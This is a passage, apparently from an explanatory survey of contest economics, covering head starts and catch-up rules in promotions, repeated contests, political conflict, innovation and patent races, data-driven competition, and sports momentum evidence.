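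Winning without the advantage is stronger evidence of ability, so it should earn a larger head start. Suppose the ability gap is again 5 points and one employee has a net advantage of 3 points in round one, after accounting for any difference in effort. If the firm knows which employee had the advantage, the best head start is 6.3 points if that employee wins and 10.1 if the other wins. If it doesn't know, the best single head start is 7.7.

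In this example, separate head starts make the employees' chances of promotion more equal but barely improve selection. With the single head start, the firm promotes the advantaged employee 55% of the time, and selective efficiency is 73.8%. With separate head starts, the figures are 51% and 74.0%.

The employees' responses add to both benefits. Under either rule, the disadvantaged employee works harder in round one but does not fully close the gap. The larger head start gives that employee more reason to win round one, so the net advantage shrinks further. Drugov and colleagues proved this for small differences in ability. They also found that if the initial advantage is small too, separate head starts narrow the difference in how well off the two employees expect to be.

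They take this as support for programs such as mentoring for women or grants that consider family background. They also warn that a rule requiring equal treatment at the promotion stage can carry earlier inequalities forward. However, the firm in their model knows exactly how large the advantage is and that it has nothing to do with ability. The advantage also no longer directly affects performance after round one.

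### When selection and effort call for the same bias

The head start of about 0.80 standard deviations also appeared in the earlier illustration, where it maximized total effort. This is not a coincidence. In a footnote, Drugov and colleagues report that when the employees know no more than the firm and the ability gap is close to zero, the bias that is best for selection also maximizes effort. The formula for selective efficiency shows why. For a small gap h, it is approximately

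S = 1/2 + h · [g(b) + g(0)(2G(b) − 1)]

The expression in brackets equals the effort per rival in the earlier illustration. The best head start raises it by 30%, so the firm gets 30% more effort and its improvement over a coin toss is also 30% larger. The match depends on effort being equally hard in both rounds. If effort is easier in the first round, the head start that maximizes total effort is larger.

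A firm that only wants to pick the more able employee avoids the commitment problem described earlier, because it still has reason to apply the head start after round one. In Drugov and colleagues' model, the firm chooses the bias after seeing the first result, so their conclusions do not depend on the firm keeping a promise.

### Does this entrench luck?

Critics argue that fast tracks turn early good fortune into a lasting advantage. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. A common example is hockey, where youth teams group players by year of birth and players born in the first half of the year are over-represented in the National Hockey League.

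In *Selecting the Best*, an earlier draft of the 2026 paper, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2024) accept that making luck persist seems "at odds with meritocratic principles". They argue that an organization cannot avoid this if it wants to choose the most able person and has only noisy rankings to go on. Ignoring the first result would stop early luck from lasting, but it would also throw away evidence about ability.

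How much this evidence is worth depends on the ability gap. With a gap of 5 points, ignoring round one lowers selective efficiency from 74% to 69%. With a gap of 0.1 points, it lowers efficiency by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while the first winner's chance of promotion falls from 79% to 50%. The reply is therefore weakest when luck matters most. Drugov and colleagues point out that a small difference in ability may matter far more in the higher job than in the contest. The firm in their model cares only about picking the abler employee, but a firm that also cared even slightly about evening out early luck could still decide that the tiny gain from counting round one is not worth it.

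The reply also assumes that there are only two candidates and that the firm sees only rankings. If the firm could see exact margins and luck were normally distributed, early luck would no longer count for more than late luck. But the first winner would still get the promotion 75% of the time when the candidates are almost equally able.

Workers who get early raises or promotions are more likely to get later ones. This could be because they are more able, so career data do not settle how much the fast track itself matters. Drugov and colleagues cite American evidence that favors the ability explanation and Japanese evidence that points to an effect of the fast track.

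Their model keeps ability fixed, so the head start changes who wins round two but not how able anyone is. But the first winner may also learn from mentoring or a research grant, and so could be the better choice by the end even if the first win was pure luck.

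## What happens when winning itself brings an advantage?

In most of the contests discussed so far, a designer decided how much to help the winner or loser of an early round. But winning can itself bring an advantage, as when a grant strengthens a research team's next application. Nobody chooses the size of that advantage, and the rivals have to take it as given.

Clark and colleagues studied this situation as a series of T all-pay auctions between two equal rivals. Every round has its own prize of v, so a rival who is behind always has something to win. Each win adds a head start of s in all later rounds, and the rivals' wins cancel out, so a rival who is M wins ahead starts the next round with a head start of Ms.

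The laggard expects no net gain from the rest of the series. The most that winning a round can do for their position is to bring the score level, and when the score is level the rivals spend everything they could hope to gain by getting ahead. The laggard therefore competes only for the round's own prize, v. The leader competes for v plus the value of a bigger lead in later rounds, which the formulas below call a. In round t, average efforts are:

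leader's effort = (v − Ms)² / 2v

laggard's effort = (v² − M²s²) / 2(v + a)

For a leader who is at least two wins ahead, a = 2s(T − t), because winning a round instead of losing it leaves the lead two wins larger, and each win is worth s in every remaining round. A leader who is only one win ahead has more to lose, because a defeat erases the lead, so a = s(T − t)(T − t + 3)/2.

In their 2015 working paper, Clark and colleagues also use 2s(T − t) for a one-win lead, which overstates the laggard's effort if at least two more rounds follow. Correcting this does not change their main results.

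When the score is level, both rivals compete for v and for the value of a one-win lead, which gives:

total effort = v + s(T − t)(T − t + 1)/2

### An eight-round example

Suppose there are eight rounds, each prize is worth 1, and each win brings a head start of 0.05. Without the win advantage, the rivals would spend a total of 1 in every round. With it, they spend 2.4 in round one and, if the score is level, 1.75 in round three, 1.3 in round five and 1.05 in round seven. Spending falls because a lead is worth less when fewer rounds are left.

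A head start of 0.05 barely affects a single round. In round eight, a rival who is one win behind spends about 0.50 on average against the leader's 0.45, and wins almost exactly half the time. The same deficit matters much more in round two, where the leader still spends 0.45 but the laggard spends 0.21 and wins just 21% of the time. (The uncorrected formula gives 0.31.) The leader has 2.35 at stake in round two, because the advantage in the next six rounds depends on keeping the lead, while the laggard has only 1 at stake. Most of the early winner's momentum therefore comes from the prize spreads, and very little from the head start itself.

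The table follows a series in which the same rival wins every round.

| Round | Leader's head start | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The leader eases off as the head start grows. From round two on, the laggard tries harder after each defeat because the leader has less and less future advantage to defend. By round five, the laggard exerts more effort than the leader. Since the prize is 1 and the laggard breaks even on average, the laggard's average effort in each round from round two on equals their chance of winning it. Even after seven straight defeats, that chance is 44%.

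Clark and colleagues proved that when winning brings an advantage, in any series of at least five rounds, a player who keeps losing will start working harder than the leader before the final round. The larger the win advantage, the sooner this happens. In an all-pay best-of-three, by contrast, the loser of the first round gives up. In the version they published in 2018, Clark and colleagues also find that the player who is behind always works harder than the leader at some stage, most likely late in the series or when far behind.

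### Why total effort stays the same

Over the whole series, the rivals' combined effort averages vT, whatever the size of s. They start out equal, and in an all-pay auction between equals neither expects a net gain, so their combined effort must on average equal the total value of the prizes, which is 8 in the example.

The win advantage changes when the rivals exert effort. In the example, average total effort is 2.40 in round one, 0.66 in round two and 0.95 in round three, where the rivals are sometimes level again. After that it stays between 0.73 and 0.84. If s were 0.14, the rivals would exert about 4.9 of their total effort of 8 in round one. A research funder who wants good work every year would dislike this pattern, even though total effort is no lower.

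The result depends on the rivals starting out equal and on luck playing no part. In the two Tullock rounds described earlier, a head start for the first winner lowered total effort, while a multiplier raised it. The rivals in the example also care as much about the last prize as about the first. If they discount the future, a lead is worth less and the rival who is behind works harder in the early rounds.

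Winning can also weaken the loser instead of strengthening the winner, for example by making the loser's effort less effective. Suppose there are three rounds, each with a prize of 1. If each win gives a head start worth 0.2, the leader's effort in round two is 0.32 and the laggard's is 0.34. If each loss instead makes the loser's effort 20% less effective, the leader's effort is 0.40 and the laggard's is 0.29. Total effort over the three rounds is 3 in both cases, but with the handicap it is the laggard who exerts less effort in round two.

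### When a lead ends the fight

Clark and colleagues' formulas apply when s is less than v/(T − 1). Below this limit, even a player who has lost every previous round finds the last one worth contesting. If s is larger, a lead can become unbeatable. With prizes of 1 and a win advantage of 0.2, a player who is five wins ahead has a head start of 1. The other player then gives up for good, and the leader collects every remaining prize without effort. A very long series can reach this point even if the advantage from each win is small, and Clark and colleagues compare such a series to a race.

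Total effort still equals the total value of the prizes, because equal rivals compete harder for a lead they expect to be unbeatable. If one win ended the contest in the eight-round example, their combined effort in round one would be 8.

When prizes vary from round to round, competition can stop and later resume. Suppose three rounds have prizes of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and each win brings a head start of 0.1. The second prize is too small for the loser of the first round to pursue, so the leader takes it unopposed. The last prize is large enough for the trailing rival to compete again, even though the leader's head start is now 0.2. The rivals spend 0.6 in round one, nothing in round two and 0.4 in round three. If the last prize were also too small to pursue, all their spending would occur in round one.

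### When the laggard has more to gain from a win

If one rival is ahead before the first round, total effort can fall below the value of the prizes. In a single all-pay auction for a prize of 1, for example, a head start of 0.1 reduces total effort to 0.9. Clark and Nilssen (2018) asked in *Beating the Matthew Effect* whether an organizer who cannot remove the head start could recover the lost 0.1 by splitting the prize over two rounds.

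They found that splitting the prize does not help if winning round one would strengthen both rivals equally. It can help if the laggard would gain more from a win than the leader would. Suppose the leader starts 0.1 ahead. Winning round one would add another 0.1 to the leader's score in round two, but the laggard would get 0.5 from winning it. The organizer offers a prize of 0.7 in round one and 0.3 in round two.

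| Winner of round one | Winner's head start in round two | Total effort in round two | Winner's expected gain in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial leader | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Initial laggard | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

Winning round one is therefore worth 0.9 to the leader and 1.0 to the laggard. The laggard's extra 0.1 exactly offsets the leader's head start. The laggard wins round one 55% of the time. The rivals' combined effort is 0.955 in round one and averages 0.045 in round two, which brings the total back to 1.

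The organizer can recover the full value of the prize only if the laggard's win advantage exceeds the leader's by at least three times the initial head start. If the difference is between two and three times the head start, splitting the prize recovers only part of the loss. If the difference is less than twice the head start, the organizer can do no better than a single round.

Clark and Nilssen mention the competition between Betamax and VHS video recorders. Many people considered Betamax the better technology, but VHS tapes could record for longer. VHS attracted more users, which led to more film titles and more repair shops, and it eventually overtook Betamax. This shows that winning early customers can overturn a technical lead. But the argument for splitting the prize requires that VHS had more to gain from those customers than Betamax did, which the example does not show.

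An organizer may also be able to choose whether the rivals act at the same time or one after the other. Protopappas (2025), in *Optimal Timing in Competition for Advantage*, studied two rivals of different ability who compete first for a lower cost of effort and then for a prize. The organizer gets the most effort in the second stage by having both rivals act at the same time in the opening stage, rather than letting the stronger one move first.

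### When one win transfers the whole advantage

In Clark and colleagues' series, a laggard several wins behind can reduce the lead only one step at a time, but in a fight over control of a government, a single victory may bring the army, the police and the treasury. Mehlum and Moene's *King of the Hill* (2008) models such struggles as an endless series of contests between an incumbent and a challenger, in which effort is less burdensome for the incumbent. The winner of each round enjoys the benefits of power for that period and is the incumbent in the next. In the iterated incumbency contest described earlier, one defeat could also remove the whole advantage, but the only prize came at the end.

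Take the version with Tullock rounds. Suppose holding power is worth 1 per period, a payoff one period later is worth 0.9 as much as the same payoff today, and the same advantage is available to both sides. If S is the incumbent's chance of winning a round, then:

value of winning = 1 / (1 − 0.9(2S − 1))

total effort = 2S(1 − S) × value of winning

| Weight of the incumbent's effort | Incumbent's chance of keeping power | Value of winning a round | Total effort per round |
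|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.43 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.17 | 0.70 |
| 19 | 95% | 5.26 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 99% | 8.49 | 0.17 |

A moderate advantage makes each fight less even but increases effort, because victory also brings a better position in later fights. Power changes hands less often, so a government can be stable even when the struggle for power is intense. When the advantage is very large, the challenger's chances are so poor that effort collapses. The table describes the equilibrium in which both sides behave alike. Mehlum and Moene show that other equilibria can exist when the advantage is large and the rivals are patient.

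An advantage that only one side can use also makes winning worth more to both. Suppose A's effort counts double when A is the incumbent, but B gets no advantage from holding power. In a single contest, this would lower total effort from 0.50 to 0.44. In the repeated contest, total effort rises to 0.51 when A is in power and to 0.59 when B is. B fights hard to keep A out because removing A later would be difficult. Power changes hands in 39% of rounds, down from 50% without the advantage.

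Mehlum and Moene use this to explain why outside support for a government may fail to deter its opponents. They cite Ethiopia's 2006 intervention in Somalia, after which the fighting escalated. Their model offers one possible reason, but opponents may also have fought harder because they resented foreign troops. In *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry* (2016), they add that conflict can be most wasteful when the two sides are unequal and holding power also brings an advantage.

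A weak challenger can be worse off if winning would make it stronger. Suppose each unit of effort costs A ten times as much as it costs B, and neither side gets an advantage from holding power. As challenger, A wins 9.1% of the time, and its expected gain over all future rounds is about 0.083. Now suppose taking power would halve A's cost of effort. B has more to lose and resists harder, so A's chance of winning falls to 8.3% and its expected gain to about 0.069.

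Such a challenger could benefit from promising not to use its future advantage, if the incumbent believed the promise. Mehlum and Moene suggest this may be why Turkey's Islamist party won power only after promising to respect the secular state and democratic principles.

### Advantages from effort instead of winning

A team that narrowly loses a grant competition still keeps what it learned while preparing its application. Clark and Nilssen distinguish between advantages from winning and advantages from past effort. A narrow victory brings as much advantage as a wide one if only winning matters, but if past effort matters, a rival who loses narrowly is almost as strong in the next round as the winner. Clark and Nilssen cite a model by Kovenock and Roberson in which the rival who made more effort in one round gets a head start in the next, and the size of the head start depends on the difference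 in effort.

Beviá and Corchón (2010), in *Endogenous Strength in Conflicts*, studied a similar case, in which two rivals divide a prize in each of two rounds. Their main example is a war in which each country's strength in the second battle depends on how much territory it held after the first. A country's share of the territory depends on its effort and initial strength, not luck.

An advantage based on each rival's share of spending can raise effort more than an advantage from winning, because equal rivals stay equal. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 1 in each of two rounds, and their strength in round two is proportional to their shares of spending in round one. Together they spend 1 in round one, twice as much as in a single contest, because both want to avoid falling behind. They spend the same amount, so round two is even and they spend another 0.5 in total. Over both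 rounds they spend 1.5, compared with 1 if the rounds were unrelated.

If the rivals instead play two ordinary Tullock rounds and the first-round winner's effort counts for more in the second, one of them always starts the second round with an advantage. Total effort peaks at only 1.125, when the winner's effort is multiplied by three.

When the rivals start unequal, an advantage based on shares can widen the gap. Suppose one country's effort counts twice as much as the other's, so it has two-thirds of the combined strength. It also works harder in round one, because extra territory is worth more to it in round two. It wins 78% of the territory and begins round two with 78% of the combined strength. Beviá and Corchón call this an avalanche effect.

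The gap can also narrow if territory matters less. If territory determines only half of the combined strength in round two and the countries split the other half equally, the stronger country's share of strength falls from 67% to about 60%.

The prospect of a second round can make the weaker country spend more or less in round one, depending on how weak it is. Against a rival twice as strong, it spends 0.25, slightly more than the 0.22 it would spend in a single contest, because it wants to avoid becoming weaker still. Against a rival three times as strong, it spends 0.15 instead of 0.19, because it has too little chance of gaining territory to make extra effort worthwhile.

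## Do leaders or laggards invest more in innovation races?

Firms that race to innovate usually earn profits along the way, and those profits depend on how far ahead or behind each firm is. A lead is therefore valuable even if the race never ends. If the leader invests more than the laggard, the gap between them tends to grow, which economists call increasing dominance. Harris and Vickers found this pattern in their model of a research race, but the only prize in that model comes at the end.

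### Where the two firms earn more together

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied two firms whose efforts and luck change the gap between them. They found that the gap tends to move toward positions where the firms' combined profits, minus their effort costs, are higher.

Suppose firm A is one step ahead of firm B, and the next innovation will either put A two steps ahead or bring B level. A's prize spread is its payoff when two steps ahead minus its payoff when level. B's prize spread is its payoff when level minus its payoff when two steps behind. A's spread minus B's therefore equals the firms' combined payoff at a two-step gap minus their combined payoff when level. So the leader has more at stake exactly when a two-step gap is worth more to the two firms together than being level.

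For example, ignoring effort costs, suppose a leader two steps ahead earns 7 and the laggard earns nothing. If a price war leaves level firms with only 2 each, the leader would lose 5 if the laggard caught up, and the laggard would gain 2. But if level firms earn 4 each, perhaps because their products appeal to different customers, the leader would lose 3 and the laggard would gain 4, so the laggard has more reason to invest.

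Budd and colleagues call this the joint-profit effect. They also describe joint-cost effects, which arise because some positions require less effort than others. In the best-of-three contest, for example, the leader has more at stake because a deciding round would require further effort.

Costs can also favor the laggard. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found that the pattern of effort costs and the movement of the gap can reinforce each other. In some equilibria the laggard works harder even though every other effect favors the leader. Knowing how profits vary with the gap is therefore not always enough to predict who will invest more.

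### When the laggard works harder

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied patent races with a single prize. They found that a laggard should drop out if the leader can make sure of staying ahead, even if the laggard's chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. The laggard needs some hope of overtaking the leader to stay in the race.

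Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reached a different result by changing how past research helps a firm. In earlier models, firms complete a series of stages, and finishing one only brings a firm closer to the prize. The leader works harder because it has less far to go. In Doraszelski's model, research builds up a stock of knowledge that can produce the discovery later, even if the firm spends nothing more. Neither firm earns anything until one makes the discovery and patents it. The other then earns a fifth as much by imitating the discovery.

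A firm with a large stock of knowledge can cut its spending and still have a good chance of winning. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. It makes the laggard spend more than the leader in three of the four versions of the model in which past research matters. The laggard gradually catches up, both because it adds more knowledge than the leader and because forgetting and staff turnover erode both stocks by the same percentage, so the leader loses more. The leader is still more likely to win, because the laggard's extra effort does not immediately make up for its smaller stock.

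In the fourth version, knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates. The leader then spends more than the laggard early in the race, and the laggard spends more only after their combined knowledge is large enough.

A laggard may also raise its spending when the leader gets further ahead. The race will then probably end sooner, so the laggard would have to sustain high spending only briefly. Doraszelski found that a firm responds this way if it has enough knowledge of its own, and cuts back otherwise.

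Doraszelski gives two examples of reactions to rivals. After the chipmaker Transmeta launched a low-power processor in 2000, Intel promised to match it. After the company Celera set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome, the public Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Intel was behind on power use, so its response fits the model. But the Human Genome Project had started first and Celera was the underdog, so its case shows a leader responding to a threat.

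Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, found that both leaders and laggards may invest heavily, but at different times. Firms in this model compete for lasting leadership, and a firm's lead is how many more innovations it has introduced than its rival. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to put its lead out of reach, while a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead, or at least to keep its rival from getting that far ahead.

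Firms therefore don't always compete hardest when they are level, unlike the players in the tug-of-war with Tullock rounds. Doraszelski also reports that, for a given amount of combined knowledge, the two firms spend the most when their stocks are unequal, except in the version of the model where knowledge becomes more productive as it grows.

### When the leader eases off

Leaders may also invest less because a bigger lead adds little to their profits. This happens in models of step-by-step innovation, such as that of Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers (2001). *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) extends that model to study patents.

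Their model economy has many industries, each with two firms that make the same product. Every innovation by a leader raises its output per worker by 5%. The leader sets its price at the laggard's cost of production, takes all the sales and keeps the difference between the two firms' costs. With a lead of n steps, its profit as a share of sales is:

profit share = 1 − 1.05^(−n)

This comes to 4.8% for a one-step lead, 9.3% for two steps and 39% for ten. Firms that are level charge only their production cost and earn nothing, and a laggard also earns nothing. Combined profit therefore rises with the gap, but each further step adds less than the one before.

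In the main version, a laggard needs only one successful innovation to draw level, however far behind it is. When patents never expire, each firm in a level industry makes 0.35 innovations a year on average. A leader one step ahead makes 0.29, and its rate falls further as the lead grows. A laggard makes 0.22, regardless of the size of the gap. The leader therefore invests more than the laggard when the lead is small, but less when it is large enough.

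Aghion and colleagues had suggested that firms with large leads should get less patent protection, so that more industries would return to a level race, where firms invest most. Acemoglu and Akcigit concluded that firms with large leads should get more protection.

### More protection for bigger leads

In Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, patents expire at random, and when one does, the laggard copies the leader's technology and draws level. Expiry is therefore a catch-up rule. The government can choose a different average patent life for each size of lead, and Acemoglu and Akcigit found that welfare is highest when firms with small leads get very little protection and firms with large leads get full protection.

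| | Patents never expire | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average patent life with a one-step lead | unlimited | 1.4 years |
| Average patent life with a two-step lead | unlimited | 12.5 years |
| Patent life with a lead of three steps or more | unlimited | unlimited |
| Innovations a year, each level firm | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Innovations a year, one-step leader | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Innovations a year, one-step laggard | 0.22 | 0.12 |
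| Share of industries that are level | 24% | 46% |
| Growth rate of the economy | 1.86% | 2.04% |

A one-step leader invests more under this policy because it could lose its lead at any time and would be much safer with a bigger one. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this the trickle-down effect, since protecting firms three steps ahead also motivates firms one or two steps ahead. Meyer's bias toward the first winner works similarly. A policy that treats all leads alike lacks this benefit. If the government must choose one patent life for every lead, the best choice in this version is a patent that never expires.

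Easier imitation makes laggards innovate less. A firm one step behind innovates about half as much as before, because it can probably copy the leader soon anyway. Under the best policy, it is about six times as likely to catch up through an expired patent as through its own research. In a simpler version of the model, where leads stop at two steps and research costs rise in proportion to the innovation rate, raising the expiry rate for one-step leads by 0.1 a year raises the leader's innovation rate by 0.1 and lowers the laggard's by the same amount.

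In the main version, growth comes from innovations by leaders and by firms that are level with their rivals. A laggard's innovation only matches what the leader can already do, so the laggard's lost research does not directly reduce growth.

Acemoglu and Akcigit emphasize the trickle-down effect, but in their figures the increase in growth comes from level industries. Averaged over the whole economy, these contribute about 0.23 innovations per industry a year under the best policy, up from 0.17. Industries with a leader contribute about 0.19, down from 0.21, because there are fewer of them. Each level firm innovates less than before, since a one-step lead is now worth less, but nearly twice as many industries are level. The trickle-down effect lets the policy level more industries while discouraging leaders less than a shorter patent life for everyone would.

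The size of the gain depends on how laggards catch up. Acemoglu and Akcigit also studied versions in which each ordinary innovation by a laggard closes only one step of the gap. They compared the best policies in these versions against a baseline of 50-year patents, because permanent patents would leave hardly any industries level. The table gives growth rates under the policies that maximize welfare.

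| How laggards catch up | Full or 50-year protection | Best policy that treats all leads alike | Best policy that depends on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One innovation closes the whole gap | 1.86% | 1.86% | 2.04% |
| One step at a time | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| One step at a time, or all at once by paying for a license | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| One step at a time, or by leaping ahead of the leader | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

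When laggards must catch up one step at a time, varying a leader's protection with the size of its lead restores the growth that a uniform policy would lose, but growth is no faster than under 50-year patents. This policy still raises welfare, because smaller leads mean lower prices.

The largest gain comes when a laggard can build on the leader's technology and overtake it. The laggard may then have to pay a fee for infringing the leader's patent. Under the best policy, this fee is zero when the leader is one step ahead, and more than twice as high when the leader is five steps ahead as when it is two steps ahead. A laggard one step behind then innovates more often than the leader, 0.47 times a year against 0.39, partly because it has two lines of research. Its innovations also contribute directly to growth when it overtakes the leader.

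Making leaps easier can also discourage laggards. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews studied a race in which firms can also try a "crazy" way of innovating. Making this cheaper raises the laggard's effort when the gap is large. When the gap is small, it lowers the laggard's effort, because falling far behind becomes less of a threat and getting far ahead becomes less profitable.

Acemoglu and Akcigit's growth rates come from simulations with plausible parameter values, and they say they did not aim to give practical policy advice. The general pattern held when they changed the size of each innovation and how quickly the returns to research diminish. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2006), also found that growth is highest when firms further ahead get more protection.

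As motivation, Acemoglu and Akcigit point to the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which began in 1998. Research spending by Microsoft and other large software firms then fell relative to the industry average. This would fit the idea that firms invest less when they expect less protection as leaders. But Acemoglu and Akcigit acknowledge that smaller firms may have begun to spend more, or that something unrelated to the case may have been responsible.

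### Learning by doing

A firm can also build a lead without investing in research. In learning by doing, a firm learns to produce more cheaply as it produces more. The firm that has sold more can charge less, so it sells more and learns more. Cabral and Riordan's 1994 model is the standard account of how this can make the leader increasingly dominant. Because a sale today improves a firm's position tomorrow, both firms cut their prices to win early customers, and two equal firms earn less than they would if there were nothing left to learn.

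A leader's cost advantage can shrink even as its sales lead grows. Suppose a product costs 10 to make at first, and each unit sold lowers the cost by 1 until it reaches 5. A leader that has sold four units has a cost of 6, and a laggard that has sold one has a cost of 9. If the leader then sells four more and the laggard two more, their costs are 5 and 7. The leader's sales lead has grown from three units to five, but its cost advantage has fallen from 3 to 2.

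*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) explains why the market in Cabral and Riordan's model does not tip permanently to one firm. Some customers always prefer the laggard's product, so the laggard keeps selling and learning. Eventually both firms reach the lowest possible cost and share the market equally. If no customers liked the laggard's product enough to accept its higher price, its sales could stop before it caught up, and the market could tip.

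### Learning from customer data

Search engines, digital maps and recommendation services improve as they collect data from their users. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, studied an incumbent and a newcomer that learn in this way. In each period, every customer buys from whichever firm offers the better combination of quality and price, so one firm takes the whole market. Once a firm wins, it keeps winning, but this does not explain which firm wins first.

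Whether leaders or laggards invest more depends on how much both firms can still learn. Suppose each period of sales improves a product by 1 point, up to a maximum of 10, and a benefit one period later is worth 0.9 times as much as one today. An incumbent's five periods of data make its product 5 points better today, but by Hagiu and Wright's formula, a newcomer with no data needs a product that is otherwise only 2.8 points better to win the market. The newcomer can sell below cost at first because it expects to earn the money back once its product has improved.

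The same lead in data helps an incumbent less when it has little left to learn. If the incumbent has ten periods of data and the newcomer five, the newcomer's product needs to be only 1.3 points better in other respects to win. A newcomer that learns faster can win without this advantage. If each period of data improves its product by 1.5 points instead of 1, it wins from five periods behind.

This result depends on firms being able to set prices. If both products had to be free, a newcomer could not make up for its lack of data by offering early customers a discount. Customers would choose whichever product was better today, and the newcomer in the first example would need the full 5-point advantage.

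Hagiu and Wright also looked at the case where a firm starts learning from data only once it has a minimum amount, and stops learning at a maximum. When neither firm has reached the minimum, bringing both closer to it helps the firm with more data, because its advantage arrives sooner. Once both are learning, bringing them closer to the maximum helps the firm with less data, because the other's advantage will not last as long.

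In the basic model, when one firm takes the whole market, it is the firm that will create more value in the long run. However, customers do not benefit from the winner's later improvements, because the winner raises its price until it is only just the better choice. If the product improves while people are using it, customers want to choose what others will choose. An incumbent that everyone expects to win can then beat a newcomer that would have created more value. In their policy article *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright nevertheless judge that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

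Prüfer and Schottmüller found a much stronger tendency toward monopoly. In their model, firms invest in quality, and data about users make further improvements cheaper. The market tips to one firm from almost any initial difference in quality. The leader can match any improvement by the laggard at lower cost, so the laggard gives up. The leader then has little reason to innovate either, so it invests little and keeps the market.

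The two models differ in whether learning can run out. Prüfer and Schottmüller set no upper limit on quality, so the leader's data always make it cheaper for the leader to improve. They acknowledge that with a limit, a laggard that kept some customers would catch up, as in learning by doing. Hagiu and Wright's results also hold without a limit, but their newcomer can attract customers with low prices, while firms in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model compete only through investment. A market is therefore most likely to tip to the firm with more data when those data keep making improvements cheaper and a rival cannot win customers by charging less.

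The arguments for and against making a leader share its data also differ between models. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing removes the leader's cost advantage, which stops the market from tipping without weakening the leader's incentive to innovate. Sharing could raise or lower overall welfare, but is likely to raise it if data make innovation much cheaper.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, a newcomer that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to compete for customers before then. Suppose the incumbent's data are worth 10 points, and the newcomer has no data but a product that is otherwise 5 points better. Without sharing, the newcomer wins immediately by selling below cost. If the law will give it the data after one period, it waits. The incumbent can then charge customers 5 points more in that first period than they would have paid for equal value without sharing,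 and customers never recover this loss. If the newcomer's product is not otherwise better, it would not have sold below cost anyway, and sharing helps customers by making the newcomer a stronger competitor. The later version, *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023), also considers privacy rules and acquisitions made to obtain a rival's data.

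## What do experiments and sports data show about momentum?

A contestant who wins twice in a row may have momentum or may just be better. Suppose one of two players has a 70% chance of winning each round, regardless of earlier results. The winner of round one will then also win round two 58% of the time, even without momentum. To measure momentum, researchers have to compare winners and losers who started with the same chance of winning.

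Researchers also have to find out why a win helps. Strategic momentum comes from unequal prize spreads. Psychological momentum occurs when an earlier win changes a contestant's confidence or motivation and so raises their chance of winning again. Both produce streaks, so separating them requires a setting where only one can operate.

### Tennis between equals

Malueg and Yates (2010), in *Testing Contest Theory*, used betting odds to find best-of-three tennis matches between equally skilled players. Theory predicts that most of these matches end in two sets, and that the players are equally likely to win a third set if they play one. The data supported both predictions.

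However, betting odds reflect only what people know before the match. A player who is in better form that day will tend to win both of the first two sets. If the players win one set each, the score doesn't show who is in better form, so the third set looks even. Hidden differences in form would produce the same two patterns without any momentum.

Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Does Success Breed Success?*, avoided this problem by studying balls that landed very close to a line. Whether such a ball lands in or out is mostly luck, but it changes a player's chance of winning the point. The following figures come from *Like an economist at Wimbledon*, a summary by the economics consultancy Oxera. The data covered 334,813 points in 3,561 professional matches from 2005 to 2009. Winning a point raised the chance of winning the next one by 7.2% for balls within 4 cm of a line, and by 5% for balls between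 2 and 6 cm away. The effect appeared for men but not for women.

The momentum effect was strongest when the score in a game was level or one point apart, and it vanished when one player was far ahead, such as at 4–0 or 5–0. Gauriot and Page consider this compatible with strategic momentum, though they could not rule out a psychological cause. The difference between men and women is hard to explain by strategy alone, because the scoring rules give both the same incentives.

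Momentum in professional best-of-three matches increases with heat and air pollution. This fits the strategic explanation, because both make a deciding set more unpleasant and tiring, so the loser of the first set gains less from tying the match.

### Teams that are slightly behind

Berger and Pope found in 2011 that basketball teams slightly behind at half-time were more likely to win, which is the opposite of momentum. The small deficit may have motivated them. Teams just behind and just ahead should be about equally good, so comparing them largely removes differences in ability.

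The finding has not held up well. In *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2023) found no such effect in large samples of Australian football, American football and rugby matches. In basketball, the effect was significant only in men's professional games from the period Berger and Pope had studied, and not in other seasons, college games or the women's professional league. In a 2020 version of the paper, the pooled results across sports were consistent with no effect. The original result may therefore have been a coincidence, although these tests do not cover teams that are far behind.

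In some professional soccer tournaments, two teams play each other twice, once at each team's ground, in random order. The team that plays at home first is more likely to be ahead after the first game, for reasons unrelated to its ability. If being ahead made a team try harder, playing at home first would be an advantage. The data show no such advantage, and trailing teams gain or lose almost nothing by taking more risks.

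This contradicts the theory less than it may seem to. In a two-game tie, unlike a best-of-three, both games always take place, and goals from the first carry over to the second. The earlier models in which performance is effort plus luck predict that the leader and the laggard will exert equal effort in that case.

### When there is nothing to gain by strategy

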